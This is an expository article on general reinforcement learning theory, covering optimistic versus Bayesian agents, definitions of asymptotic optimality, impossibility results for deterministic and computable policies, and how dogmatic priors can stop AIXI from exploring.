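# Asymptotic optimality and error bounds as design criteria for general reinforcement learning agents

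## The setting and the two parts of an agent

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent has to work out from the rewards how to do better. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, that what happens next depends only on the present situation, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. General reinforcement learning drops these assumptions. What happens next may depend on the whole past, and one bad action may permanently reduce the reward the agent can get.

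Theorists can't prove that an agent will do well when it knows so little about its environment, so they prove weaker guarantees. They show that the agent eventually acts almost as well as it can from the situation it has reached, or that it makes only a limited number of serious errors. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) use such guarantees to design agents. They split an agent into two parts. One part turns experience into a finite set of hypotheses about the environment, and the other uses that set to choose an action.

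### Histories, environments and policies

At each discrete time step t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. All three come from finite sets. The full record a₁o₁r₁ … a_t o_t r_t is the history h_t. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

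A policy is a function from histories to actions, or to probabilities over actions. A deterministic environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns the next observation and reward. A stochastic environment ν instead assigns a probability ν(o, r | h, a) to each observation o and reward r, and these probabilities sum to 1 for every history h and action a. Deterministic environments are the special case where all these probabilities are 0 or 1. During learning, a single wrong prediction permanently rules out a deterministic hypothesis, while an unlikely observation only makes a stochastic one less credible.

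A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. This probability is the product, over all time steps, of the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the observation and reward that follow. The agent's data therefore depend on its own behaviour. For example, an agent that never opens a door collects no data about the room behind it, however long it runs.

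The setting also places the agent outside its environment, and the two interact only through actions and observations. Leike calls this the dualistic model and thinks it is accurate for chess or a video game. It is less accurate for a physical robot, whose processor is part of the world it acts on.

### Value and the effective horizon

An infinite sum of rewards may diverge, so the agent weights later rewards less. Under geometric discounting with a factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of policy π in environment ν after history h is

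V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) · E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … ],

where t is the next step and the expectation runs over the futures that π and ν generate from h. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1, the scaling that Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also adopt. Sunehag and Hutter leave the factor out, so their values run up to 1/(1 − γ), and a tolerance of ε in their theorems corresponds to (1 − γ)ε here. The optimal value V⋆(ν, h) is the highest value that any policy attains in ν from h.

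Suppose γ = 0.9. A policy that collects a reward of 0.5 at every step has value 0.5. A policy that collects nothing for five steps and then 1 at every step has a higher value, 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the wait is seven steps, the second policy's value drops to about 0.48, which is lower than the first's.

Values also obey a recursion, the Bellman equation. When π takes action a after h,

V(π, ν, h) = Σ ν(o, r | h, a) · [ (1 − γ) r + γ V(π, ν, haor) ],

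where the sum runs over observations and rewards and haor is the history one step longer. Geometric discounting fits this recursion because it is time-consistent: the relative weight of two future rewards is the same from whichever step one looks. An agent that starts on an optimal plan in a known environment therefore has no reason to abandon it halfway. Sunehag and Hutter's proofs for deterministic environments depend on this property.

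The effective horizon measures how far ahead such an agent has to look. For a tolerance η, Kim and Lee define it as the smallest number of steps H after which the remaining discount weight, γ^H, is at most η. This is log η / log γ, rounded up, or roughly ln(1/η)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.05 it is 29 steps, so an agent that plans 29 steps ahead and ignores the rest misjudges any value by at most 0.05.

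The horizon grows quickly as γ approaches 1. For γ = 0.99999, Sunehag and Hutter put it at 100,000 steps, which is 1/(1 − γ) without the logarithmic factor. Including that factor, with a tolerance of 0.05, raises it to about 300,000. No planner can simulate that many steps before every move. Sunehag and Hutter point to a practical Bayesian agent that searches only to the end of the current episode, which is one game of Pac-Man out of the thousand it will play. This would be harmless in a known environment, but in an unknown one the agent has little reason to use any of the current game for learning, and it may keep a poor policy for all thousand games.

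### How this differs from a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment where the probabilities of the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. The latest observation is called the state. It contains everything the agent needs to know, so at least one optimal policy is a table with one action per state. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) cites several algorithms for discounted MDPs with error bounds that grow only polynomially in the number of states and actions.

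Such bounds are possible because states recur. An agent in an MDP with fifty states can keep returning to them, count what follows each action, and estimate the probabilities from the counts. In the general setting, the agent has to condition on its history, and no history occurs twice because each is one step longer than the last. Without some restriction, a million steps of experience may give the agent no information about the next one. Sunehag and Hutter restrict the set of environments the agent has to consider. Their results depend on the size of that set, not on whether the environments in it are Markov or stable over time.

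Leike lists other assumptions that general reinforcement learning drops. One is full observability, which fails for a shopper who has to remember what is missing at home because nothing in the supermarket shows it. Another is ergodicity, the assumption that the agent gets from any state to any other in finite expected time whatever policy it follows. Atari games come close to satisfying this because the same game starts again after every loss, but a robot that drives off a cliff can't start again. Leike points out that one can always rewrite a general environment as a partially observable MDP whose hidden states are the histories, but there are then infinitely many states and the agent never visits the same one twice, so the rewriting doesn't make learning easier.

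### Classes, mixtures and AIXI

An environment class M is the set of environments that a claimed guarantee covers. It could be a list of ten simulators or the set of all computable environments. The usual assumption, realizability, is that the true environment μ belongs to M. This assumption is strong for a list of ten simulators, but Leike considers it weak when M is as broad as the set of all computable environments.

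A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a weight w(ν) > 0 for each member of a finite or countable class, with the weights summing to 1. The weighted average

ξ(o₁r₁ … o_t r_t | a₁ … a_t) = Σ w(ν) · ν(o₁r₁ … o_t r_t | a₁ … a_t)

is itself an environment, the Bayesian mixture. Experience shifts the weights. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write the update as a single multiplication: after each step, the weight of ν changes by the ratio of the probability that ν gave to the new observation and reward to the probability that ξ gave. If ν gave 0.8 and the mixture gave 0.5, the weight of ν rises by a factor of 1.6. The value of a policy in the mixture is then the average of its values in the members, under the updated weights. And because μ is one of the members, ξ gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability. In the terms of the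 theory, ξ dominates μ.

AIXI is the agent that follows a policy of maximal value in ξ. Sunehag and Hutter use the name for any countable class of environments with positive weights, which is the sense needed here. Aslanides and colleagues call that agent AIξ and reserve AIXI for the universal class, which contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The prior weight of ν is then proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, so simpler environments get more weight. No program can compute AIXI in this narrower sense.

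### Optimal under a prior, or in every environment

By construction, no policy does better than AIXI under the designer's prior ξ. But the rewards come from the true environment μ, and Sunehag and Hutter object that a policy that is best under ξ may do much worse in μ.

For example, an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 chooses between two levers at each step. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The right lever always gives 0.9 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B. Pulling right once and then settling on the better lever is worth 0.9 in A and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.55 in B, while staying on the left is worth 0.6 in both. A Bayesian agent with prior weight w on A therefore tries the right lever only if 0.9w + 0.55(1 − w) exceeds 0.6, which requires w > 1/7. With w = 0.1, the agent always pulls left. The left lever gives the same reward in A and B, so the agent never gets evidence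 that would change the weight. If A is true, the agent stays 0.3 below the optimal value at every step, even though all its choices are optimal under its prior.

A guarantee for the class excludes this agent, because it has to hold whichever of A and B is true. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, require the agent to eventually play optimally in every environment of the class. Formally, the criterion compares V(π, μ, h_t) with V⋆(μ, h_t) for each μ in M, along the histories that π generates in μ. Both values start from the same history, so the agent is not penalized for opportunities it has already lost. Otherwise, no agent could meet the criterion in some classes. For example, if one of two indistinguishable actions leads to full reward forever and the other to none, and the class contains both arrangements, then whichever action the agent picks first leaves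 it with no reward in one of them.

A designer who has good evidence against environment A should use it. A prior makes this possible, whereas a guarantee that treats every environment in the class alike ignores the evidence. However, the weights are hard to choose when the class is enormous. The universal prior was meant to be neutral, but it depends on program length, which depends on the programming language (formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine). Although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, it notes that under some universal priors AIXI never converges to optimal action. Requiring only Pareto optimality does not help much either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another, and Leike proves that every policy meets this condition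 in the class of all computable environments.

### Hypotheses and decisions

Sunehag and Hutter's framework has two functions. The hypothesis-generating function G takes a history and returns a finite set of environments. The decision function f takes a finite set of environments and returns an action. After history h the agent acts by

a = f(G(h)).

The decision function depends on the history h only through the environments in G(h), each conditioned on h so that its predictions start from the present. One way to build G is to start with an initial set of environments and revise it after each step by a fixed rule.

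They consider two kinds of decision function. A strictly rational one assigns weights to the environments in the set and follows the policy with the highest weighted average value, as a Bayesian would. An optimistic one follows

π° ∈ arg max_π max_{ν ∈ G(h)} V(π, ν, h)

and takes the first action of π°. The agent considers every pair of a policy and a candidate environment, finds the pair with the highest value, and acts as if that environment were the true one. At the next step it does the same with the new set. When the set has only one member the two kinds of decision function agree.

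In the lever example, the pair with the highest value is environment A and the policy of always pulling right, at 0.9, so the optimist pulls right. If A is true, the agent is optimal from the start. If B is true, the reward of 0.1 contradicts A, G drops A, and the agent pulls left from then on. The agent is then suboptimal for only one step, where its value is 0.55 and the optimal value is 0.6, regardless of how likely A was thought to be.

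An optimistic agent does not explore everything, though. If the right lever gave a reward of at most 0.5 in every candidate environment, the agent would never pull it and so never learn exactly how bad it was. Sunehag and Hutter consider this an advantage, since knowing could not change what the agent should do.

Several known agents fit the framework:

| Agent | What G(h) contains | Decision function |
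|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent, including AIXI | The mixture ξ, conditioned on h | Strictly rational |
| Optimist for a finite deterministic class | Every member consistent with h | Optimistic |
| Optimist for a finite stochastic class | Every member whose probability for h is at least a fixed fraction of the highest that any member gives | Optimistic |
| Optimistic AIXI | The same finite set of stochastic environments throughout, conditioned on h | Optimistic |
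| Interval estimation in MDPs | Every MDP whose transition probabilities lie within confidence intervals computed from h | Optimistic |

For the Bayesian agent with a finite class, G(h) could instead contain all the members of the class, with the averaging done in f. The agent would choose the same actions because values are linear in the environment.

*The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) describes model-based interval estimation, in which the agent computes confidence intervals for the transition probabilities and rewards, uses them to bound the value of each action, and takes the action with the highest upper bound. The intervals start wide and shrink with data, so a rarely tried action looks attractive until the agent has tried it enough. Sunehag and Hutter cite the method as an example of what they want, with strong error bounds, in a narrower setting. It does not quite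 fit their definition, which requires G(h) to be finite, because a confidence interval contains infinitely many probabilities. For continuous classes, they cover the class with finitely many small balls and keep only the centres, which loses some accuracy.

Agents that alternate between collecting reward and pure exploration fit this two-part division less well. One such agent, MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), runs tests whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree enough. It picks the test where they disagree most, even if the option it tests cannot be the best. Sunehag and Hutter reject that decision function as irrational by their axioms. They accept how MERL discards hypotheses, however, and separating the two parts lets them keep its G while replacing the rest with an optimistic f.

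Some agents fall outside the framework. Kim and Lee's AIQI has hypotheses about returns rather than environments. For each available action, it predicts the discounted reward over a fixed number of coming steps. It takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. Because returns depend on what the agent itself will do later, assuming that the truth is among the hypotheses means assuming something about the agent as well as the environment. Under that assumption, Kim and Lee prove that the agent's value eventually stays within a chosen ε of the optimum. They say that every earlier agent with established optimality results in the general setting was model-based, meaning that it used explicit hypotheses about the environment.

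Sunehag and Hutter use axioms of rational choice to restrict f, and they choose the optimistic decision function for all their new agents. They use asymptotic optimality and error bounds to guide the choice of G, so G depends on what the designer is willing to assume. If every candidate dominates the truth, G can always return the same set, conditioned on the history, and removing candidates would only weaken the guarantee. If the truth is one of finitely many deterministic environments, G should remove the ones that experience contradicts and add none. If there are finitely many stochastic environments that need not dominate the truth, experience may never contradict any of them outright, so G has to remove those that have become too implausible, at some risk of removing the truth. If the designer knows only that the truth is somewhere in an infinite list, G has to start with a few candidates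 and keep adding more.

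## Asymptotic optimality: three definitions and what rules them out

Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to eventually act optimally in every environment of its class. Its three versions differ in how they still allow the agent to make serious errors.

### The value gap

For a policy π and a true environment μ, let

Δ_t = V⋆(μ, h_t) − V(π, μ, h_t)

be the value gap after t steps. It lies between 0 and 1. The three definitions each set a condition that must hold for every μ in the class:

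- Strong asymptotic optimality: Δ_t → 0 with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: E[Δ_t] → 0.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: (Δ_1 + … + Δ_n)/n → 0 with probability 1, as n grows.

Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that a randomised agent satisfies the version in mean. Because the gap Δ_t always lies between 0 and 1, the version in mean holds exactly when, for every ε > 0, the probability that Δ_t exceeds ε tends to zero.

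The Bayesian agent that always pulls the left lever has Δ_t = 0.3 at every step if environment A is true, so it fails all three definitions. The optimist has Δ_t ≤ 0.05 at the first step and Δ_t = 0 afterwards, so it satisfies all three in the class containing A and B.

Both values in the gap start from the history that π itself has produced, so an agent in a "hell" state, where every policy earns nothing forever, has a gap of zero.

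Hutter's older self-optimising property is stricter. It requires the gap to vanish along every infinite history, including those the policy would never produce. If any policy has this property in some class, AIXI has it too. Lattimore and Hutter note that their weakly optimal agent can't have even an averaged form of the property, because the agent learns only if it chooses its own actions.

### Which definition implies which

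Strong optimality implies the other two. If the gap tends to zero, so does its running average, and because the gap is bounded, so does its expectation. Leike's diagram of these implications has no arrow in either direction between weak optimality and optimality in mean.

An example from Leike and colleagues shows that an agent can be weakly optimal without being strongly optimal. One arm of a slot machine always pays 1 and the other pays 0. The agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good arm at all other steps. Just before each bad pull, the gap is at least 1 − γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 0.9. The gap returns to this level infinitely often, so the agent is not strongly optimal. But each bad pull adds at most 1 to the sum of all the gaps, and only 20 bad pulls occur in the first million steps. The average gap over those steps is about 0.00002 and keeps falling toward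 zero, so the agent is weakly optimal.

Nothing in this example is random, so the expected gap equals the gap, and the agent is not optimal in mean either. Conversely, an agent can be optimal in mean but not weakly optimal. Suppose that at each step 2^k the agent decides, with probability 1/k, to pull the bad arm until step 2^(k+1). The expected gap tends to zero because 1/k does. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, so with probability 1 the agent makes this decision infinitely often. By the end of each such stretch, it has spent at least about half of its steps so far on the bad arm, so its average gap keeps returning to about one half.

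Both definitions permit infinitely many serious errors. The probability that an agent optimal in mean makes one at a given step tends to zero, while a weakly optimal agent makes them in a fraction of time steps that tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter admit that using a plain average over time is somewhat arbitrary, since one could instead require the number of serious errors in n steps to grow more slowly than log n. They chose the weakest condition of this kind that still seemed meaningful to them, but under some ways of discounting no agent can satisfy even that.

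### Discounts whose horizon grows

Geometric discounting gives the agent the same horizon at every age. Lattimore and Hutter also want to cover agents that become more far-sighted over time, as people generally do when they grow older. They give each time step k its own weight γ_k ≥ 0. The weights must have a finite sum, and the total weight from step t onwards, Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + …, must stay positive. The value from step t is then the expected value of

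(γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …) / Γ_t,

which again lies between 0 and 1. Geometric discounting is the case γ_k = γ^k.

With weights γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. The weights from step t onward sum to Γ_t = 1/t, so an agent at step 1,000 places half of its remaining weight on the next 1,000 steps, and an agent at step 1,000,000 places half on the next 1,000,000.

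### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem concerns deterministic policies, which map each history to a single action, in the class of all computable deterministic environments. The theorem has three parts, and all the proofs use the fact that whatever the policy fails to try is valuable in some environment in the class.

According to the first part, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if a program can compute the discount weights. The proof uses two actions, up and down, and no observations. In environment μ, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the best policy is to play up every time, which has value 1/2.

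Suppose that π is strongly optimal, so its value in μ tends to 1/2. Call a run of downs "long" if its steps carry more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. For γ = 0.9, three downs in a row are enough, because they carry 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. At the start of a long run, π's value is at most 3/4 of 1/2, which is at least 1/8 below 1/2. This can happen only finitely often, so there is a step T after which π never makes a long run of downs.

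A second environment, ν, is identical to μ until step T. After that, up still pays 1/2, and down still pays 0 until the agent completes one long run of downs. From the last down of that run onward, every down pays 1. Because π never makes such a run, it receives the same rewards in ν as in μ. It therefore takes the same actions, and its value is at most 1/2. A policy that always plays down earns nothing before the reward unlocks, but that period carries at most a quarter of the discount weight, so the policy's value is at least 3/4. The gap is at least 1/4 at every step after T, so π is not strongly optimal in ν. With γ = 0.9, always playing down is worth 0.81, and the gap is at least 0.31.

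The argument does not require π to be computable, because it uses only the number T, and a program for ν can contain any fixed number. The discount must be computable, because the program has to determine when a run is long enough. Lattimore and Hutter think that strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discounts, but that those discounts would be too strange to be of practical interest.

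The same construction also rules out optimality in mean for deterministic policies, because optimality in mean coincides with strong optimality when nothing is random. Allowing a small permanent gap does not help much. A deterministic policy whose gap eventually stays below some ε smaller than 1/8 would also have to stop making long runs in μ, and would then have a gap of at least 1/4 in ν.

### What randomising changes

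The proof depends on there being a last long run. A deterministic policy in μ produces a single sequence of actions, so if its long runs lose too much value to keep recurring forever, they end at some step T. But a randomised policy can keep making long runs forever while the probability of starting one tends to zero.

In the example with γ = 0.9, suppose that at each step t the agent independently plays down with probability t^(−1/3) until it unlocks something. This probability is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.01 at step 1,000,000, and as it tends to zero, so does the gap in μ. But the probability of three downs in a row is roughly 1/t, and the sum of 1/t diverges, so with probability 1 the agent completes three downs infinitely often, and if the true environment is ν, the agent discovers this.

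A general agent needs a more careful method, because it doesn't know in advance which sequences of actions matter. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that a randomised agent called Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if its horizon stays bounded.

### No computable policy is even weakly optimal

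The second part of the theorem applies to every discount function. If π is computable, then so is an environment that, after each history, gives a reward of 0 for the action π would take and 1 for any other. In this environment π always receives 0, while a policy that always takes a different action receives 1 at every step. The gap is always 1, so its average is also 1.

This construction fails against an incomputable policy because the environment would also be incomputable, and so outside the class. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable agent with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to their environment suggests that randomness can't help. With two actions, an environment that computes the agent's action probabilities to within 0.05 can always give a reward of 1 for an action that the agent takes with probability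 at most 0.55, and 0 for the other. The agent's value then never exceeds 0.55, while the optimal value is 1.

This would be a serious obstacle to building an agent with guarantees for all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter reply that the harmful environment is about as complex as the policy and has to be tailored to it, and that the world does not generally seem adversarial in this way. They concede that the reply is weaker when the environment contains another learning agent, since each agent could gain by becoming more complex than the other.

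Another way to make the agent computable is to use a smaller class of environments. A program can list all deterministic finite-state MDPs with rational rewards, and for that class, they say, their weakly optimal agent is computable, given a source of random numbers. No program can list all computable deterministic environments and nothing else, because no program can always determine whether a candidate will keep producing outputs.

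### With a growing horizon, exploration takes too long

A weakly optimal agent may explore forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends exploring tends to zero. The last part of the theorem shows that no deterministic policy, computable or not, can do this under the weights 1/(k(k+1)).

The proof again uses the actions up and down. In environment μ, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4, so exploring loses only 1/4 per step. Environment ν is the same until some step T. From then on, after a run of downs from a step t to step 2t, every further down gives a reward of 1. An agent that plays down forever from a late step t gets 1/4 during the run, which carries about half of the weight, and 1 afterwards, for a value of about 5/8. A policy that never completes such a run gets at most 1/2, so its gap and its long-run average gap both stay at about 1/8 or more.

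To avoid this for every T, the agent would have to complete infinitely many runs from t to 2t. But in μ, each run takes as many steps as the agent has taken before it. During the first half of the run, the gap exceeds 1/16 because at least a quarter of the weight still falls on downs. That half makes up a quarter of the first 2t steps, so the average gap at the end of the run is at least 1/64. Waiting longer between runs does not help, because the runs get longer in proportion.

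This problem does not arise under geometric discounting. When γ = 0.9, three downs are enough to test for the hidden reward at any step. An agent could run this test at every step that is a power of two and still have an average gap that tends to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter proved the negative result only for these weights, and expected it to extend to other horizons that grow in proportion to time. Leike reports that Lattimore later proved a general version: no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments if the horizon does not grow more slowly than time. Lattimore also proved that a weakly optimal policy exists for any countable class of stochastic environments if the horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than time. The table compares three discounts, with the horizon defined as the number of steps that carry 95% of the remaining weight.

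| Weight of step k | Horizon at step 1,000 | Horizon at step 1,000,000 | Weakly optimal policy for all computable environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9^k | 29 | 29 | Exists |
| e^(−√k)/√k | About 200 | About 6,000 | Exists |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 19,000 | 19,000,000 | No deterministic one |

Lattimore and Hutter say that if a designer tries to avoid this choice by dropping discounting and considering only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, all their negative results still hold and their positive result fails.

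### A weakly optimal agent under geometric discounting

The positive result is an explicit agent for the class of all computable deterministic environments, under any geometric discount. The agent has a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … of all the environments in the class. Its model at any time is the first environment on the list consistent with everything it has observed. Most of the time it follows the optimal policy for this model.

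It also explores in bursts, during which it chooses every action by a coin toss. At each step i it starts a burst with probability 1/i, and the burst lasts about log i steps. With natural logarithms, the first million steps contain on average about 14 bursts, each at most about 14 steps long, and roughly 100 steps of exploration in total.

The first of the proof's three steps is to show that the model eventually stops changing. The agent never returns to an environment that experience has contradicted, so it only moves forward through the list, and it can't move past the true environment. The final model ν may differ from the true environment μ, but it is consistent with everything the agent ever observes.

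Second, the optimal policy for ν must be optimal in μ on average. Otherwise, its value in μ would fall seriously short of optimal on more than a vanishing share of steps. The burst probabilities 1/i are just large enough that, with probability 1, infinitely many bursts start at such steps. If the agent played the truly optimal actions for one horizon during such a burst, it would see something that contradicts ν, because if the two environments agreed on those rewards, the gap could not be serious. Under geometric discounting the horizon has a fixed length h, and the bursts eventually become longer than h. From then on, each burst has the same positive probability, 2^(−h−1), of starting with the right actions. Over infinitely many bursts this happens with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption that ν is never ruled out.

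Third, the bursts are rare enough that the share of steps with a burst in the next h steps tends to zero, so on average the agent does almost as well as it would by always following the optimal policy for ν.

The length of the bursts matters as much as their number. If the agent explored in single steps, with probability 1/t at step t, the probability of exploring for three steps in a row would be about 1/t³. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the agent would eventually stop doing this, and it could miss a reward that requires three unusual actions in a row.

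This agent uses random numbers, so the theorem guarantees weak optimality with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter say one can make the agent deterministic by fixing in advance two infinite sequences that pass every computable test of randomness. No program can compute such sequences or find the first consistent environment on the list. The agent is therefore incomputable, as the second part of the theorem requires.

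### How long convergence takes

None of the three definitions limits how long the agent may take to perform well. Consider an environment with two actions that pays nothing until the agent plays one particular sequence of 20 actions, and then pays 1 forever. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value before the sequence is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Suppose the first consistent environment on the agent's list never pays, and the agent repeats the same action whenever it isn't exploring. Random play takes about a million steps to produce the right sequence. By step n the agent has explored for only about (ln n)²/2 steps, so it typically won't find the reward until n has more than 600 digits. The agent is still weakly optimal, because the definition concerns only the limit.

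If an agent satisfies one of the definitions for all computable environments under geometric discounting, so does a version of it that acts at random for the first trillion steps and then starts afresh, because what remains of the environment after those steps is also a computable environment.

A fixed deadline for convergence would not solve the problem. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, notes that the time an agent needs depends on the environment. For any step N, the class contains two environments that give no reward before N. From step N on, one rewards only up and the other only down. No agent can tell them apart before choosing at step N, so in at least one of them it has at least an even chance of choosing wrongly. Leike and colleagues think that concrete convergence rates are probably impossible for classes this large,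 and see a tension between a guarantee about the infinite future and a discount that gives the near future more weight.

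## Bayesian agents and the exploration that asymptotic optimality needs

The weakly optimal agent described above explores at random times that don't depend on its beliefs. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI has no separate rule for exploring and tries something new only when its beliefs imply that the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. Hutter conjectured that this would make AIXI weakly optimal in all computable stochastic environments. As *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* reports, Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010, and his result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Such an agent fails to be weakly optimal even though its predictions about what it will observe become arbitrarily accurate.

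### What a Bayesian agent learns

The total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q is the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. Suppose two observers watch the same data, one believing P and the other Q. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if P is true, and Q gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P, then with probability 1 the total variation distance between their predictions for the entire future tends to zero. This convergence is called merging.

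A Bayesian mixture ξ that dominates the true environment μ meets this condition for any policy the agent follows. The ratio z_t = ξ(h_t)/μ(h_t), which Cohen and colleagues use in a proof of their own, shows why the predictions converge. When μ generates the data, the expected next value of z_t equals its current value. A nonnegative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The limit of z_t is positive because z_t can't fall below the prior weight w(μ). Each new observation multiplies z_t by the observation's probability under ξ divided by its probability under μ, so these factors must approach 1. The current weight of μ is w(μ)/z_t, which doesn't shrink to zero because z_t has a finite limit.

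When values lie between 0 and 1, the values of a policy in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance between them under that policy. Leike concludes that for any policy π that the agent follows,

V(π, ξ, h_t) − V(π, μ, h_t) → 0 with probability 1.

The agent therefore learns the value of its own policy, but not necessarily that of any other policy, because merging applies only to the data its own policy produces. The Bayesian agent in the lever example always predicts the left lever's reward correctly, but it never corrects its estimate that trying the right lever has a value of 0.585, even if the true value is 0.9.

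### Why the exploration stops

A small class of environments shows how a Bayesian agent can permanently stop exploring. The agent has two actions, up and down, and up always gives a reward of 1/2. In environment μ, down always gives 0. In environment ν_k, down gives 0 before step k and 1 from step k onward. The agent has γ = 0.9, and its prior gives μ a weight of 1/2 and ν_k a weight of 2^(−k−1).

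Suppose the agent tries down at step n and gets nothing. This rules out ν_1 to ν_n, and the odds that μ is false are now 1 to 2ⁿ. If μ is true, the agent would lose 0.05 by trying again, because it would forgo one reward of 1/2. If μ is false, it would gain at most 1/2. The agent should try again only if the odds that μ is false are better than 1 to 10. After a failed try at step 4 they are 1 to 16, so a failed try at step 4 or later is the agent's last.

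If that last try came at step n and the true environment is ν_k for some k greater than n, the agent sees what it would see in μ and plays up forever. From step k onward its value is 1/2 and the optimal value is 1, so the average gap tends to 1/2 and the agent is not even weakly optimal in this class.

A different prior can only delay this. Prior weights sum to 1, so the total weight of the environments the agent has not yet tested must shrink to zero, while the loss from a test stays at 0.05. Leike and Hutter (2015) describe the general problem similarly in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. An agent that discounts the future has to start exploiting before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and explores too little to correct any bias in it.

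### Bad priors

Leike and Hutter also show that the bias can be extreme. For any computable policy π, however bad, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow π. This prior still gives positive weight to every environment in the universal class, so it dominates the true environment and the agent's beliefs merge as usual.

The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ. A second environment, ρ, behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. In Leike's version, the new mixture is

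ξ′ = ε · ξ + (1 − ε) · ρ.

ξ and ρ make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so no observation changes their relative weights. Departing from π is worth at most ε, because the agent assigns probability 1 − ε to earning nothing afterwards. With ε = 0.01, the agent follows π as long as it expects π to be worth more than 0.01.

For example, suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. In a bandit problem (a choice among slot machines), such a prior can keep the agent on any arm with a positive expected reward. Leike and Hutter note an exception for the class of all ergodic MDPs, which contains no hell. If the horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is strongly optimal.

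Dogmatic priors can arise even if the designer allows only universal Turing machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with slightly longer programs. On the machine behind a dogmatic prior, the original programs need only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Imitation in the other direction adds roughly the length of a description of π and ε, which is small if π is simple. The designer would also still have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter consider their bad machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

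Another construction, the indifference prior, applies when the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps. With two actions, the machine first reads m random bits, which determine which of the agent's first m actions it swaps for the other one. It then runs an ordinary program on the resulting actions. The program receives uniformly random actions whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected reward and is optimal under this prior. AIXI's behaviour therefore depends only on how it breaks ties.

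These results also affect Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages a policy's value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same prior as the measure. With a suitable dogmatic prior, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any computable policy can also come arbitrarily close to the highest score for some choice of the measure's prior.

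### A line with a reward at the end

Dogmatic priors are artificial, but an agent can fail in the same way with a prior that gives two simple environments equal weight. Sunehag and Hutter describe a line of six states, s1 to s6. The agent starts in s1 and can move left or right. Moving left in s1 or right in s6 leaves it where it is. The reward is 0 in s1 and −1 in s2 to s5. The reward in s6 is +1 in the good environment and −1 in the bad one.

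Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent receives each reward on arrival. These values are unscaled, without the factor 1 − γ. In the good environment, the agent walks to s6 and stays there, which is worth

−(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.9⁴/(1 − 0.9) = −3.44 + 6.56 = 3.12.

In the bad environment, the agent finds out on reaching s6 and walks back to s1. It receives −1 on nine consecutive steps, which is worth

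−(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁸) = −6.13.

With equal weights, going is worth −1.50 on average and staying in s1 is worth 0, so the Bayesian agent stays. It would go only if it gave the good environment a weight above 0.66. Nothing it sees in s1 distinguishes the two environments, so its weights never change. If the good environment is the true one, the agent's value remains 3.12 below the optimum forever, or 0.16 below after rescaling both rewards and values to run from 0 to 1.

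The optimist compares the highest value possible in either environment, 3.12, with 0, and goes. If the environment turns out to be bad, the optimist loses 6.13 in finding out and acts optimally from then on.

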